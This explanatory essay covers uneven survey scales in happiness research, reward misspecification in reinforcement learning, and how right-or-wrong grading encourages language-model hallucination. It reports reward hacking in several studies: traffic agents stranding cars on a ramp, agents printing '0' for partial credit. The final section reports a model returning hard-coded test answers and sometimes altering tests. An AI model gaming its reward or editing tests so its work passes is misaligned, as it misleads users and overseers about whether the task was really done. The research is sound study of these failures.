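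The average unevenness was 0.184 for all 1,127 people. Kaiser and Lepinteur prefer the figure of 0.174, which covers the 883 who passed checks of attention and comprehension and includes two corrections. One allows for people who didn't move the sliders far enough from their starting points. The other sets the score to 0 for people whose gaps were nearly equal and who confirmed that they meant them to be equal. Leaving the sliders in their random starting positions would give about 0.3.

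About 36% of people said they wanted exactly equal gaps, roughly another third scored below 0.2, and very few scored above 0.5. Age, income and similar characteristics explained almost none of the variation.

A score of 0.174 is not negligible, though Kaiser and Lepinteur call it mild. A scale from 0 to 10 would have that score if half its gaps were a little over three times as wide as the other half. But people's scales were uneven in different ways, so the unevenness partly cancels out in a group. If spacing is unrelated to happiness and to group membership, only the average spacing matters for comparing groups, and its score can't be higher than the average of the individual scores.

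The task is demanding, and people may prefer equal gaps simply because they look tidy. Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore compared the result with three other methods:

- Telling a random half or so of a sample to treat the scale as evenly spaced, and comparing their answers with everybody else's, gave a score of 0.12.
- Asking people to rate their own height from 0 to 10, and comparing the ratings with their actual heights, gave 0.14. The same method with weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another.
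- Asking people directly how large each step felt, in a survey by Correa Mackliff, gave 0.12.

The methods have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement makes a strongly uneven scale unlikely. None of them fully resolves Bond and Lang's deepest objection, which is that happiness has no natural unit. Bond and Lang compare this to a world where people can't agree whether to measure height in centimeters or in the logarithm of centimeters. The slider task uses people's own sense of distance as the standard, which is reasonable, but someone who rejects that standard has no reason to prefer one order-preserving scale to another.

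### Checking 28,522 published estimates

Kaiser and Lepinteur used a realistic range for unevenness to examine how often published results depend on equal spacing. They searched 30 leading economics journals for studies of life satisfaction and happiness published from January 2010 to May 2025. They found 97 eligible papers, obtained the data for 73, and reproduced all the relevant results from those 73, a total of 1,610 regressions with 28,522 coefficients. A coefficient is the estimated effect of one factor, such as marriage or income, on the score.

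For each coefficient, they calculated the least uneven scale that would reverse its sign. Reversing a large effect takes a very uneven scale, but a less uneven one is enough when the effect varies a lot from cutoff to cutoff, because the coefficient then depends more on the relative sizes of the gaps. For the Easterlin paradox, where the lower gap has to be 2.11 times the upper one, the required unevenness is (2.11 − 1)/(2.11 + 1) = 0.36. That is about twice the average in the slider experiment, although that experiment used eleven answers rather than three.

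| Coefficients | Reversible on some scale | Reversible at an unevenness of 0.15 to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| All 28,522 | About 60% | About 25% |
| Main results that were statistically significant, in 27 papers mainly about wellbeing | About 33% | Under 2% |

Kaiser and Lepinteur describe the 25% figure as applying to published results, but 81% of the coefficients belong to control variables that the papers never printed. Many of these are close to zero, and if a researcher can't tell whether an effect is positive or negative on the usual scale, it matters little that another scale changes its sign. The results in the second row are closer to what readers of these papers rely on. About a third of those results are reversible in principle, but in 95% of these cases the scale would have to be more uneven than 0.20.

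Bond and Lang are right that reversals are often possible, but most possible reversals of well-supported results are unlikely. The best predictor that an estimate's sign was safe from reversal was a large effect relative to its statistical error. Estimates from natural experiments, such as policy reforms, were also safer than other equally precise estimates.

Changing the scale removes a result's statistical significance, at the usual 0.05 threshold, more easily than it reverses the result's sign. About 85% of results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lose significance on some scale with an unevenness of 0.15 to 0.20. Of results with p-values below 0.001, 95% stay significant on every scale that keeps the answers in order.

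Surveys on other subjects have the same problem. Kaiser and Lepinteur also reproduced 23,104 coefficients from 16 papers in the five most prestigious economics journals, on subjects such as trust, attitudes to risk and political preferences. Depending on the subject, between 44% and 58% of the coefficients would change sign on some scale, compared with 41% for wellbeing studies in the same journals.

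### Comparing the sizes of effects

Policymakers often need to know more than the sign of an effect. Governments use happiness data to estimate the monetary cost to people of unemployment, noise or crime. They divide the effect of the harm by the effect of income, and this ratio changes much more easily than the sign of either effect.

Kaiser and Lepinteur illustrate this with about 1.2 million American responses from 2008 to 2017. No spacing of the answers makes unemployment raise happiness or income lower it. On an evenly spaced scale, unemployment lowers happiness 1.647 times as much as one unit of log income raises it. Making up for unemployment would then take extra income of e^1.647 − 1, or about 4.2, times a person's current income. At the median income of $54,000, that is about $226,000 a year. With an unevenness of 0.20, this amount can be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

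The range is wider in the nine published studies that estimate both effects. On average, the ratio of the two effects can be anywhere from 2 to 5 if the spacing between answer categories is realistically uneven, and from 1 to 10 if any spacing is allowed.

A change in the estimated effect on happiness of keeping a job, relative to that of one unit of log income, can reverse the ranking of two plans even when everybody agrees that both are good. Suppose the estimates reflect cause and effect, and a government can either keep 10 people in work or raise the log income of 30 people by one unit each. If the ratio of the two effects is 2, saving the jobs is worth 20 units of log income and raising the incomes is worth 30. Saving the jobs becomes the better plan if the ratio is 5, because it is then worth 50 units.

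## Experiments that train agents on simplified rewards

Unlike people in a happiness survey, whose lives don't depend on how researchers later score their answers, an agent in training changes its behavior to raise its score. It may therefore move toward plans that a coarse measure misranks. Skalse and colleagues proved that such plans almost always exist when an agent can randomize. Experiments can test whether training leads agents to these plans and how much true reward is lost as a result.

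### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) is an early theoretical paper on this question. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot gradually changes the world to maximize a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

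Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy adds up only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, and the robot shifts resources evenly from the last two attributes to the first two:

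| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy does not distinguish between states with the same revenue and engagement. If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits must be at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

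Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove conditions under which the damage has no limit. If no attribute can rise or fall forever while the true value stays above a given level, then one of the states above that level has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can still raise the proxy by cutting an omitted attribute, so it ends up below the level. This holds for every level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

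The condition is roughly that each attribute has diminishing returns. If resources moved between attributes one for one, and each unit were always worth the same, neglecting half the attributes would not reduce the total value. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimizes without stopping and that nobody corrects the proxy while it does.

### Nine hand-made proxies

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine proxy rewards for simulators of road traffic, a COVID epidemic and blood glucose control, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward. In five of the nine cases, larger agents earned less true reward. This is called *reward hacking* when the proxy reward rises at the same time.

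| How the proxy differs from the true reward | Proxies | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Same aims, different weights | 4 | 1 |
| Different quantities standing for the aims | 4 | 3 |
| Same quantity, measured in only part of the system | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic experiment, cars join a highway from a ramp, and an agent controls some of the cars. The true goal is a short average commute, but the proxy reward is average speed. Small agents learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to brake. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

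Very different traffic can have similar average speeds. If ten cars all drive at 60 km/h, the average is 60. If one car stops and the other nine drive at 70, the average is 63, although the stopped car never arrives.

The COVID proxy ignored political cost. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept hospital use and average restrictions low but put strict rules in place when the public saw few signs of infection. In Riverraid, the true reward was the game score, and one proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Better pilots survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so this proxy worked well, except for some agents that exploited a bug to halt the plane at the start.

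In four of the five failures, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain agent size, so the drop would have been hard to predict from results with smaller agents.

Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to study failure, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often simplified rewards fail. The count also depends on how they tested for failure. It comes mainly from varying the size of the agents, but longer training also lowered the true reward in Riverraid, with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement.

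A more recent study, *Countdown-Code* (2026), suggests that training on a proxy is far from certain to fail. It trained language models on a proxy reward and used the true reward only for evaluation. Most off-the-shelf models still improved on the true reward. In later runs, the experimenters first gave models 2,000 worked examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed hacking. The three small models began hacking earlier when this share was higher, and their real performance fell as hacking emerged. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, hardly hacked even after seeing such examples.

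### Good proxies that training breaks

A proxy can fail even if it was a good guide to the true reward before training. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five settings. Three came from Pan and colleagues, but the glucose rewards were roughly swapped, so the true reward was the patient's health and the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. In the fourth, a chatbot was trained on a small reward model, a program that predicts which answers people prefer, and a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. In the fifth, a robot watered tomatoes on a grid, and the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes looked watered.

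In every setting, the proxy correlated with the true reward under a sensible base policy, such as a model of human driving. Training on the proxy alone then gave much worse results than the base policy. The table shows median true rewards from five runs, where higher is better:

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty on actions | Proxy with penalty on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
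|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as for actions | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The failures occur because the stable-mix condition does not hold. When people drive, a high average speed usually means that everybody is moving, because drivers rarely wait on a ramp indefinitely. The trained agent reaches the same high average speeds while some cars stand still. The mix of situations behind a given speed has changed, as it did for the surrogate in the heart-drug trial, so the correlation seen with human drivers no longer applies.

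The correlation between the simplified and true rewards depends on whose behavior one measures. Pan and colleagues used agents at different stages of training and found that average speed correlated negatively with the true reward in the merging task. In most of their other tasks, the correlation was strongly positive, including in some where reward hacking occurred.

### Staying near known behavior

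The two penalty columns in the table show results for Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy, which penalizes the agent for departing from the base policy, either in its choice of actions alone or in its visit counts.

The choice between penalizing actions and penalizing visit counts matters most for glucose. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each dose takes nearly the same actions, but over many doses the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. With the penalty on actions, the true reward was slightly below the base policy's. With the penalty on visit counts, the agent achieved about 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward in glucose, and 84% in traffic.

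In the pandemic it achieved only 11%. The base policy there was far from the best one, and an agent that has to stay near it can't improve much. These figures also use the best of several penalty strengths for each method, chosen by measuring the true reward, which a designer may not be able to do. The theory suggests a strength based on the proxy's correlation with the true reward, but the designer has to estimate that correlation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reports consistently better worst-case results than this method.

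### What simulators leave open

Researchers can detect hacking in a simulator because they have written down the true reward, so they can't test the case that worries designers most, in which a proxy omits something nobody thought of. The choice of true reward can also be debatable. Pan and colleagues took the glucose patient's expected costs as the true reward and medical risk as the proxy, so an agent that lowered risk by using more insulin counted as hacking. With the roles swapped, saving on insulin counted as hacking.

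For chatbots, the "true" reward is usually just a better reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train their chatbot on it because they found that, with enough optimization, a chatbot could hack it too.

The agents in these studies are also small. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks, longer training and more precise actions often lowered the true reward, so a proxy that works for a small agent in a simple world may fail for a more capable one.

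### Comparing coarse and graded rewards

The studies so far compare a proxy with the true reward. A more direct test of coarseness is to train the same model twice, once on a detailed score and once on a coarser version of it.

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a model that draws a box around the object in a photograph. The detailed score is the area shared by the drawn box and the correct box, divided by the total area that the two cover. It is 1 for a perfect match. The coarse versions count a box as a success if its score exceeds 0.5 or 0.75. The training method for the coarse rewards is the special case of the detailed one for pass-or-fail rewards, and the other settings were identical. The table shows the approximate share of photographs on which each model passed three tests:

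| Reward used in training | Score above 0.5 | Score above 0.75 | Score above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed score | 78% | 63% | 39% |
| Pass mark of 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Pass mark of 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |

The three models differ greatly in quality, but a pass mark of 0.5 ranks them as tied, though it doesn't reverse their order. Once a box passes, the coarse reward gives no further credit for improving it, and drawing more boxes during training didn't help. If a rough location is enough, however, the lowest pass mark loses nothing.

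Several other comparisons found almost no difference:

- *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) trained a model to find items on a computer screen using rewards with 2, 4, 6 or 8 levels. The average scores were 65.1%, 65.2%, 65.2% and 64.8%.
- *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) replaced a reward for exactly matching the correct answer with one for partial overlap. The average rose from 48.0 to 48.2.
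- *R3S* (2026) compared a two-level reward for translations of math problems with a three-level one. The two-level reward did slightly better, with 47.4% against 46.8%.

In the second of these, the final test counted only exact matches, so the coarse measure was the goal. The graded reward could help only by leading the model to produce more exact matches.

The same was true in a larger study of programming, *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted programs that pass every test. They compared a reward of 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. They trained three models with one learning method, and one of them with a second method too.

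The graded reward sped up early learning in the main experiment, but the advantage disappeared. With one attempt per problem, the final success rates in the four comparisons differed by −2.2 to +0.3 percentage points. With sixteen attempts, the graded reward did worse in all four, by 1.7 to 2.3 points.

The graded reward supplied more detail, since 47% of the scores in informative groups of attempts lay strictly between 0 and 1. But the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct, because a crude shortcut can pass most tests and a program with one small mistake can fail many.

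### When lumping improves a reward

A detailed score can also be worse than a coarse one because it separates answers that are equally good. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Any of that year's champions is a correct answer, but one popular reward model scored one champion at −1.3 and another at −19.3.

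Such differences can reverse the ranking of two policies even if every right answer outscores every wrong one. Suppose right answers are worth 1 and wrong ones 0, and a reward model adds 0.2 for cautious wording and subtracts 0.2 for plain wording. A plainly worded policy that is always right averages 0.8. A cautiously worded policy that is right 70% of the time averages 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.9. Counting each answer as 1 if it scores above 0.5 and 0 otherwise removes the effect of wording, so the policies average 1 and 0.7 and the ranking is correct.

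Viswanathan and colleagues prove more generally that if answers have only a few levels of true quality and the errors in the scores are less than half the gap between levels, then cutoffs halfway between the levels recover the true order, including ties.

Because nobody knows where those cutoffs are, the method estimates which scores really differ. It scores each answer four times with small random parts of the reward model switched off, to see how much the score varies. It then groups answers whose scores are probably close and uses each group's rank as the reward.

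They tested the method with four reward models, three sets of tasks and two strengths of penalty for departing from the starting policy. Grouping improved the results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and they counted no case as significantly worse. But in one case the average on a math test fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one run started answering the examples in its prompt instead of the question. With only three runs per case, that one failure widened the spread so much that the fall didn't count as significant. All the experiments started from the same language model.

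*CoRPO* (2025) found a similar benefit from a coarser scale. Replacing ten-point ratings with four-point ones raised the average score on familiar tasks from 0.37 to 0.56, but the result with sixteen attempts per task fell from 0.85 to 0.83.

Whether to simplify a reward depends on what the extra detail measures. The overlap of two boxes measures exactly what the designers wanted, so discarding it made the results worse, but much of the fine detail in a reward model's scores is error.

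### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Even a reward that ranks every pair of answers correctly can be poor for training. Common training methods draw several answers to each question and reinforce those that score above average. If all the answers score almost the same, the model learns almost nothing. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to 1/v^(1/3), where v is the variance of the rewards across the model's own answers. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

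In one experiment, researchers treated a reward model as the truth and trained five others to imitate it. They also made a copy of the true reward that ranked all answers correctly but squeezed their scores close together. The five imitations ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly, yet training the language model on less accurate reward models raised the true reward much faster than training it on the squeezed copy. For the first couple of passes through the data, one imitation even worked better than the true reward.

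After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. With longer training, the imitations stopped improving the true reward sooner and sometimes lowered it.

This problem is extreme when a task is so hard that every attempt fails. A pass-or-fail reward then gives every attempt the same score, so the agent has nothing to learn from. A graded reward can therefore be useful early in training even when only passing matters, as in the first stage of the programming experiment.

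### Stopping early

If the true reward first rises and then falls, stopping at its peak avoids the loss, but the peak is hard to recognize. In the recommendation example, the proxy rises from 6 to 10 to 14.1, and we can't tell from the proxy where the true value peaks.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested an algorithm that uses a pessimistic assumption about the true reward to decide when to stop training. It loses some true reward when further training would have helped. The potential gain from stopping early was larger when reward hacking was more severe.

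Another approach is to measure the true goal only occasionally, because measuring it at every training step would be impractical. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this for rewards based on a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. Every 20 training steps, a stronger AI judge grades answers that the training judge has also graded. A growing gap between their grades is a warning that the training reward may no longer track the true goal.

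But both judges use the rubric, so they can miss whatever it leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its untrained version on the rubric, even when strong judges applied it, but lost when similar judges compared the answers without it. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalized wordiness, irrelevance and factual errors.

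### Restricting what the agent can do

Removing harmful plans can raise an agent's true reward without changing the proxy. When Pan and colleagues rounded a traffic agent's accelerations to coarser steps, the agent earned about the same proxy reward but more true reward.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compares an agent trained on a proxy with one trained under an added constraint. Both reached a proxy reward of 23. The first agent covered things up twice and delivered nothing, for a true reward of 0, while the constrained agent never covered anything and earned a true reward of 2. The constrained agent trained for 800 episodes and the first agent for only 500, but the first agent's true reward stayed near zero throughout. The designers had to know which behavior to discourage, which is much easier in a small grid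 than in a traffic system.

One could also try to detect harmful plans by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors of this kind. In the merging task with average speed as the proxy, two of them did little better than chance. Given one acceptable and one problematic policy, one detector gave the problematic policy the higher warning score 53% of the time, and the other did so 55% of the time.

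### Adding back a distinction

Giving different rewards to outcomes that a coarse reward treats as equal can make the trained model worse. *Agnostics* (2025) trained a model to write programs in the language Lua, with a reward of 1 for programs that passed every test and 0.2 for programs that ran without an error but produced a wrong answer. The model learned to collect the 0.2, sometimes with a program that ignored the problem and printed "0". It solved fewer problems than a comparable model trained without partial credit.

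Suppose an honest attempt passes all the tests 10% of the time, runs but gives a wrong answer 30% of the time, and otherwise crashes. It earns 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16 on average, while a program that prints "0" always earns 0.2. Without partial credit, the honest attempt earns 0.1 on average and printing "0" earns nothing. Among honest attempts, a program that runs is closer to a solution than one that crashes, but this stops being true once a model writes programs only to make them run.

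*QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes an AI system that searches for medical information. When its developers gave a small bonus for well-formatted answers, formatting improved but correctness showed no clear improvement. When they gave the bonus only if the answer was also correct, both improved.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and good formatting earns 0.1. A policy that is never right but always well formatted scores 0.1, while one that is right 8% of the time but poorly formatted scores 0.08. If only correct answers can earn the formatting bonus, the first policy scores 0. A well-formatted policy then outranks the poorly formatted one only if it is right more than 0.08/1.1, or about 7.3%, of the time. The bonus can still reverse the accuracy ranking, but only between policies that are almost equally accurate.

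## Language models scored right or wrong

Many tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and developers often use the same score as a reward in training. A confident error gets the same score as "I don't know", although somebody asking about the dose of a medicine would much rather get no answer than a wrong one.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, silence 0 and an error −3. If a model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right, giving it is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−3) = −1.4 on average, so the model should stay silent. The right-or-wrong score, which lumps errors with silence, ranks the guess higher, by 0.4 to 0. As in the lumping proof, the ranking reverses because the worse member of the lump, an error, is combined with a chance of something better, a correct answer. With these values, this happens whenever the chance of being right is above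 zero and below 75%.

Penalizing errors can also reverse the ranking of whole models. Suppose two models both answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 right. One model answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets about 8 of them right and scores about 68. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the first model still scores 60, but the second scores about 68 − 3 × 32 = −28.

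### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a similar pair of models to explain why language models keep producing plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. They prove that under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, because it always earns 0 while some other response has a chance of earning 1. Developers optimize their models for tests graded this way, so they may favor models that guess.

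Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, but under its instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They conclude that adding more tests for hallucination won't be enough, because a model that admits uncertainty would still score worse on most other benchmarks. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the survey documents the incentive without measuring how strongly developers respond to it.

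The errors also arise earlier, in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if the text contains none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but right-or-wrong scoring doesn't reward that answer.

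### Stating the cost of an error

Their remedy is to add an instruction to existing tests. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because an error costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for a threshold of 90%. For 75%, the formula gives the penalty of 3 used above. (The paper prints 2, which belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

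This score has three levels instead of two, so the spacing between them matters. No single spacing suits every use, because an error does more harm in a pharmacy than in a quiz. Kalai and colleagues accept that the confidence thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, but they argue that stating them removes much of the difficulty. A model that answers whenever its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold does well at every threshold. If the test doesn't state the penalty, a model has to use one level of caution, which will suit some penalties and not others. Several national exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers and told candidates so in advance.

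With three categories, a date that is wrong by a day still counts the same as one that is wrong by a century, and no category fits a vague but true answer such as "sometime in autumn".

### Rewarding honest confidence

Another way to separate a guess from a well-founded answer is to ask for a confidence level. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with a number q, its estimate of the chance that the answer is right. The reward was

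c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, where it equals p². A guess with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.16 on average if the model reports 40%, but −0.2 if it reports 100%. Since p² grows with p, the model earns the most on average by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that answer's actual probability of being right.

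The logarithmic score, another standard way of grading forecasts, lacks this property. An honest 40% guess would earn about −0.27, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0, so the model would do better by giving answers it knew to be false. Damani and colleagues prove that suitably scaled scores avoid this problem if they can't fall below some fixed minimum.

The researchers tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The training questions required combining facts from several paragraphs, but some of the relevant paragraphs had been removed, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested the trained models on six other sets of questions. To calculate the *calibration error*, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers.

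| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence term barely reduced accuracy on the trained task and nearly eliminated the calibration error. With the right-or-wrong reward, the calibration error was 0.37, the same as for a model that gave full confidence to every answer and was right 63% of the time. On the other tasks, training with that reward made the model's calibration worse. In a separate experiment on math problems, adding the confidence term cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

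A model's stated confidence can have a low calibration error without being useful. A model that reports 62% for every answer, and is right 62% of the time, has no calibration error, but its users can't tell which answers to trust. We can test for this by measuring how often a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. On the trained task, the figure was 69% with the confidence term and 50%, no better than chance, with the right-or-wrong reward.

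The comparison is imperfect because the model with the right-or-wrong reward was never trained to state its confidence. The results also depend on how developers introduce this skill. In the math experiment, a version that was first trained on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other kinds of questions dropped significantly.

Damani and colleagues' reward doesn't train a model to stay silent, since even a poor guess receives a small positive reward on average if the model reports its odds honestly. Users decide which answers to rely on. Someone for whom a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good can ignore every answer with a stated confidence below 75%, and someone less harmed by errors can use a lower cutoff.

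### Current models with errors and silence scored apart

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge that records errors and silence separately. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*, the original version has 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. A second model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The firm reports three figures:

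- Accuracy is the share of all questions with a correct answer.
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so an error costs 1 point.
- The *hallucination rate* is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

The hallucination rate therefore describes the mix of outcomes that a right-or-wrong score groups together as not right. If every model had the same rate, the stable-mix condition would hold, and accuracy would rank the models in the same order as the net score.

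The rates are far from equal. The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and from the results page for the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The share of wrong answers, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.1 are approximate values calculated from the other published figures.

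| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 70% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 |

Accuracy ranks the first three models in the opposite order from the net score. Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers, but it also gives over four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon.

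Which model is better depends on the penalty for an error. Every model in the table that has more correct answers than another also has more wrong ones, so no comparison holds for every penalty. Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty is less than about 0.6 points. With a penalty of 3, Gemini 4 Carbon scores about 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2. With a penalty of 9, the most cautious model, Gemini 4 Argon, leads with about 29. These calculations assume that the models would answer the same questions under any penalty, but a model told that the penalty was 9 points might answer fewer.

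Some comparisons don't depend on the size of the penalty. In the results that Jackson and colleagues published in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 were both 39% accurate, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Grok 4 was wrong on about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%, so any penalty for errors puts Grok 4 ahead. The best net score at the time was 4.8. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of the score. Gemini 4 Carbon's 54 is a large improvement on 4.8, especially since the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

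Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% in October. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

### What a hallucination rate counts

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. A model that gets most questions right can have a high rate and still make few errors. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 8 wrong and leaves 2 unanswered. Its hallucination rate is 80%. Another gets 20 right, gets 40 wrong and leaves 40 unanswered, so its rate is only 50% even though it makes five times as many errors.

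The rate only roughly measures a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer, which is how Artificial Analysis describes it. It leaves out lucky guesses, because they are scored as correct, and it includes falsehoods that the model learned from its training text, even if the model has good reason to be confident in them.

These figures fit the argument that right-or-wrong scoring in training causes hallucinations, but they don't prove it. The models differ in size, training text, later training and how readily they follow the instruction to stay silent, and any of these could affect the rate. Experiments that start from the same model and change the reward are better evidence about the cause. Damani and colleagues did this, but with a single small model.

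Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations into one number. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the total, and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) makes up another 5%.

This is enough to discourage guesses unless they are fairly likely to be right. A model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 40 wrong and leaves 360 unanswered has a hallucination rate of 10%, and the test adds 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.9 = 10.5 points to its index. If the model also answers 100 of the questions it had skipped and gets half of them right, the test's contribution falls to 10.2. If it gets 70 of them right, the contribution rises to 10.6.

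### Programs that pass their tests

The programming rewards in the previous section rely on tests that run a program on particular inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. SWE-bench, one of the nine right-or-wrong benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' survey, grades repairs to real software the same way.

Suppose the task is to write a program that converts temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the tests cover 0, 20 and 100 degrees. A program that does the calculation passes, but so does one that only stores the three expected answers and is useless for any other temperature. A real solution and an imitation therefore get the same score.

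Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released with the model in February 2025, says that the model did this occasionally. Most often it returned the expected test values directly, and sometimes it changed the tests to match its program. This typically happened after several failed attempts at a general solution, and Anthropic traced the behavior to reward hacking during training. More recently, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) warned users of GPT-6.2 Astra about reward hacking and described the model as very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's judgment, given without a rate.

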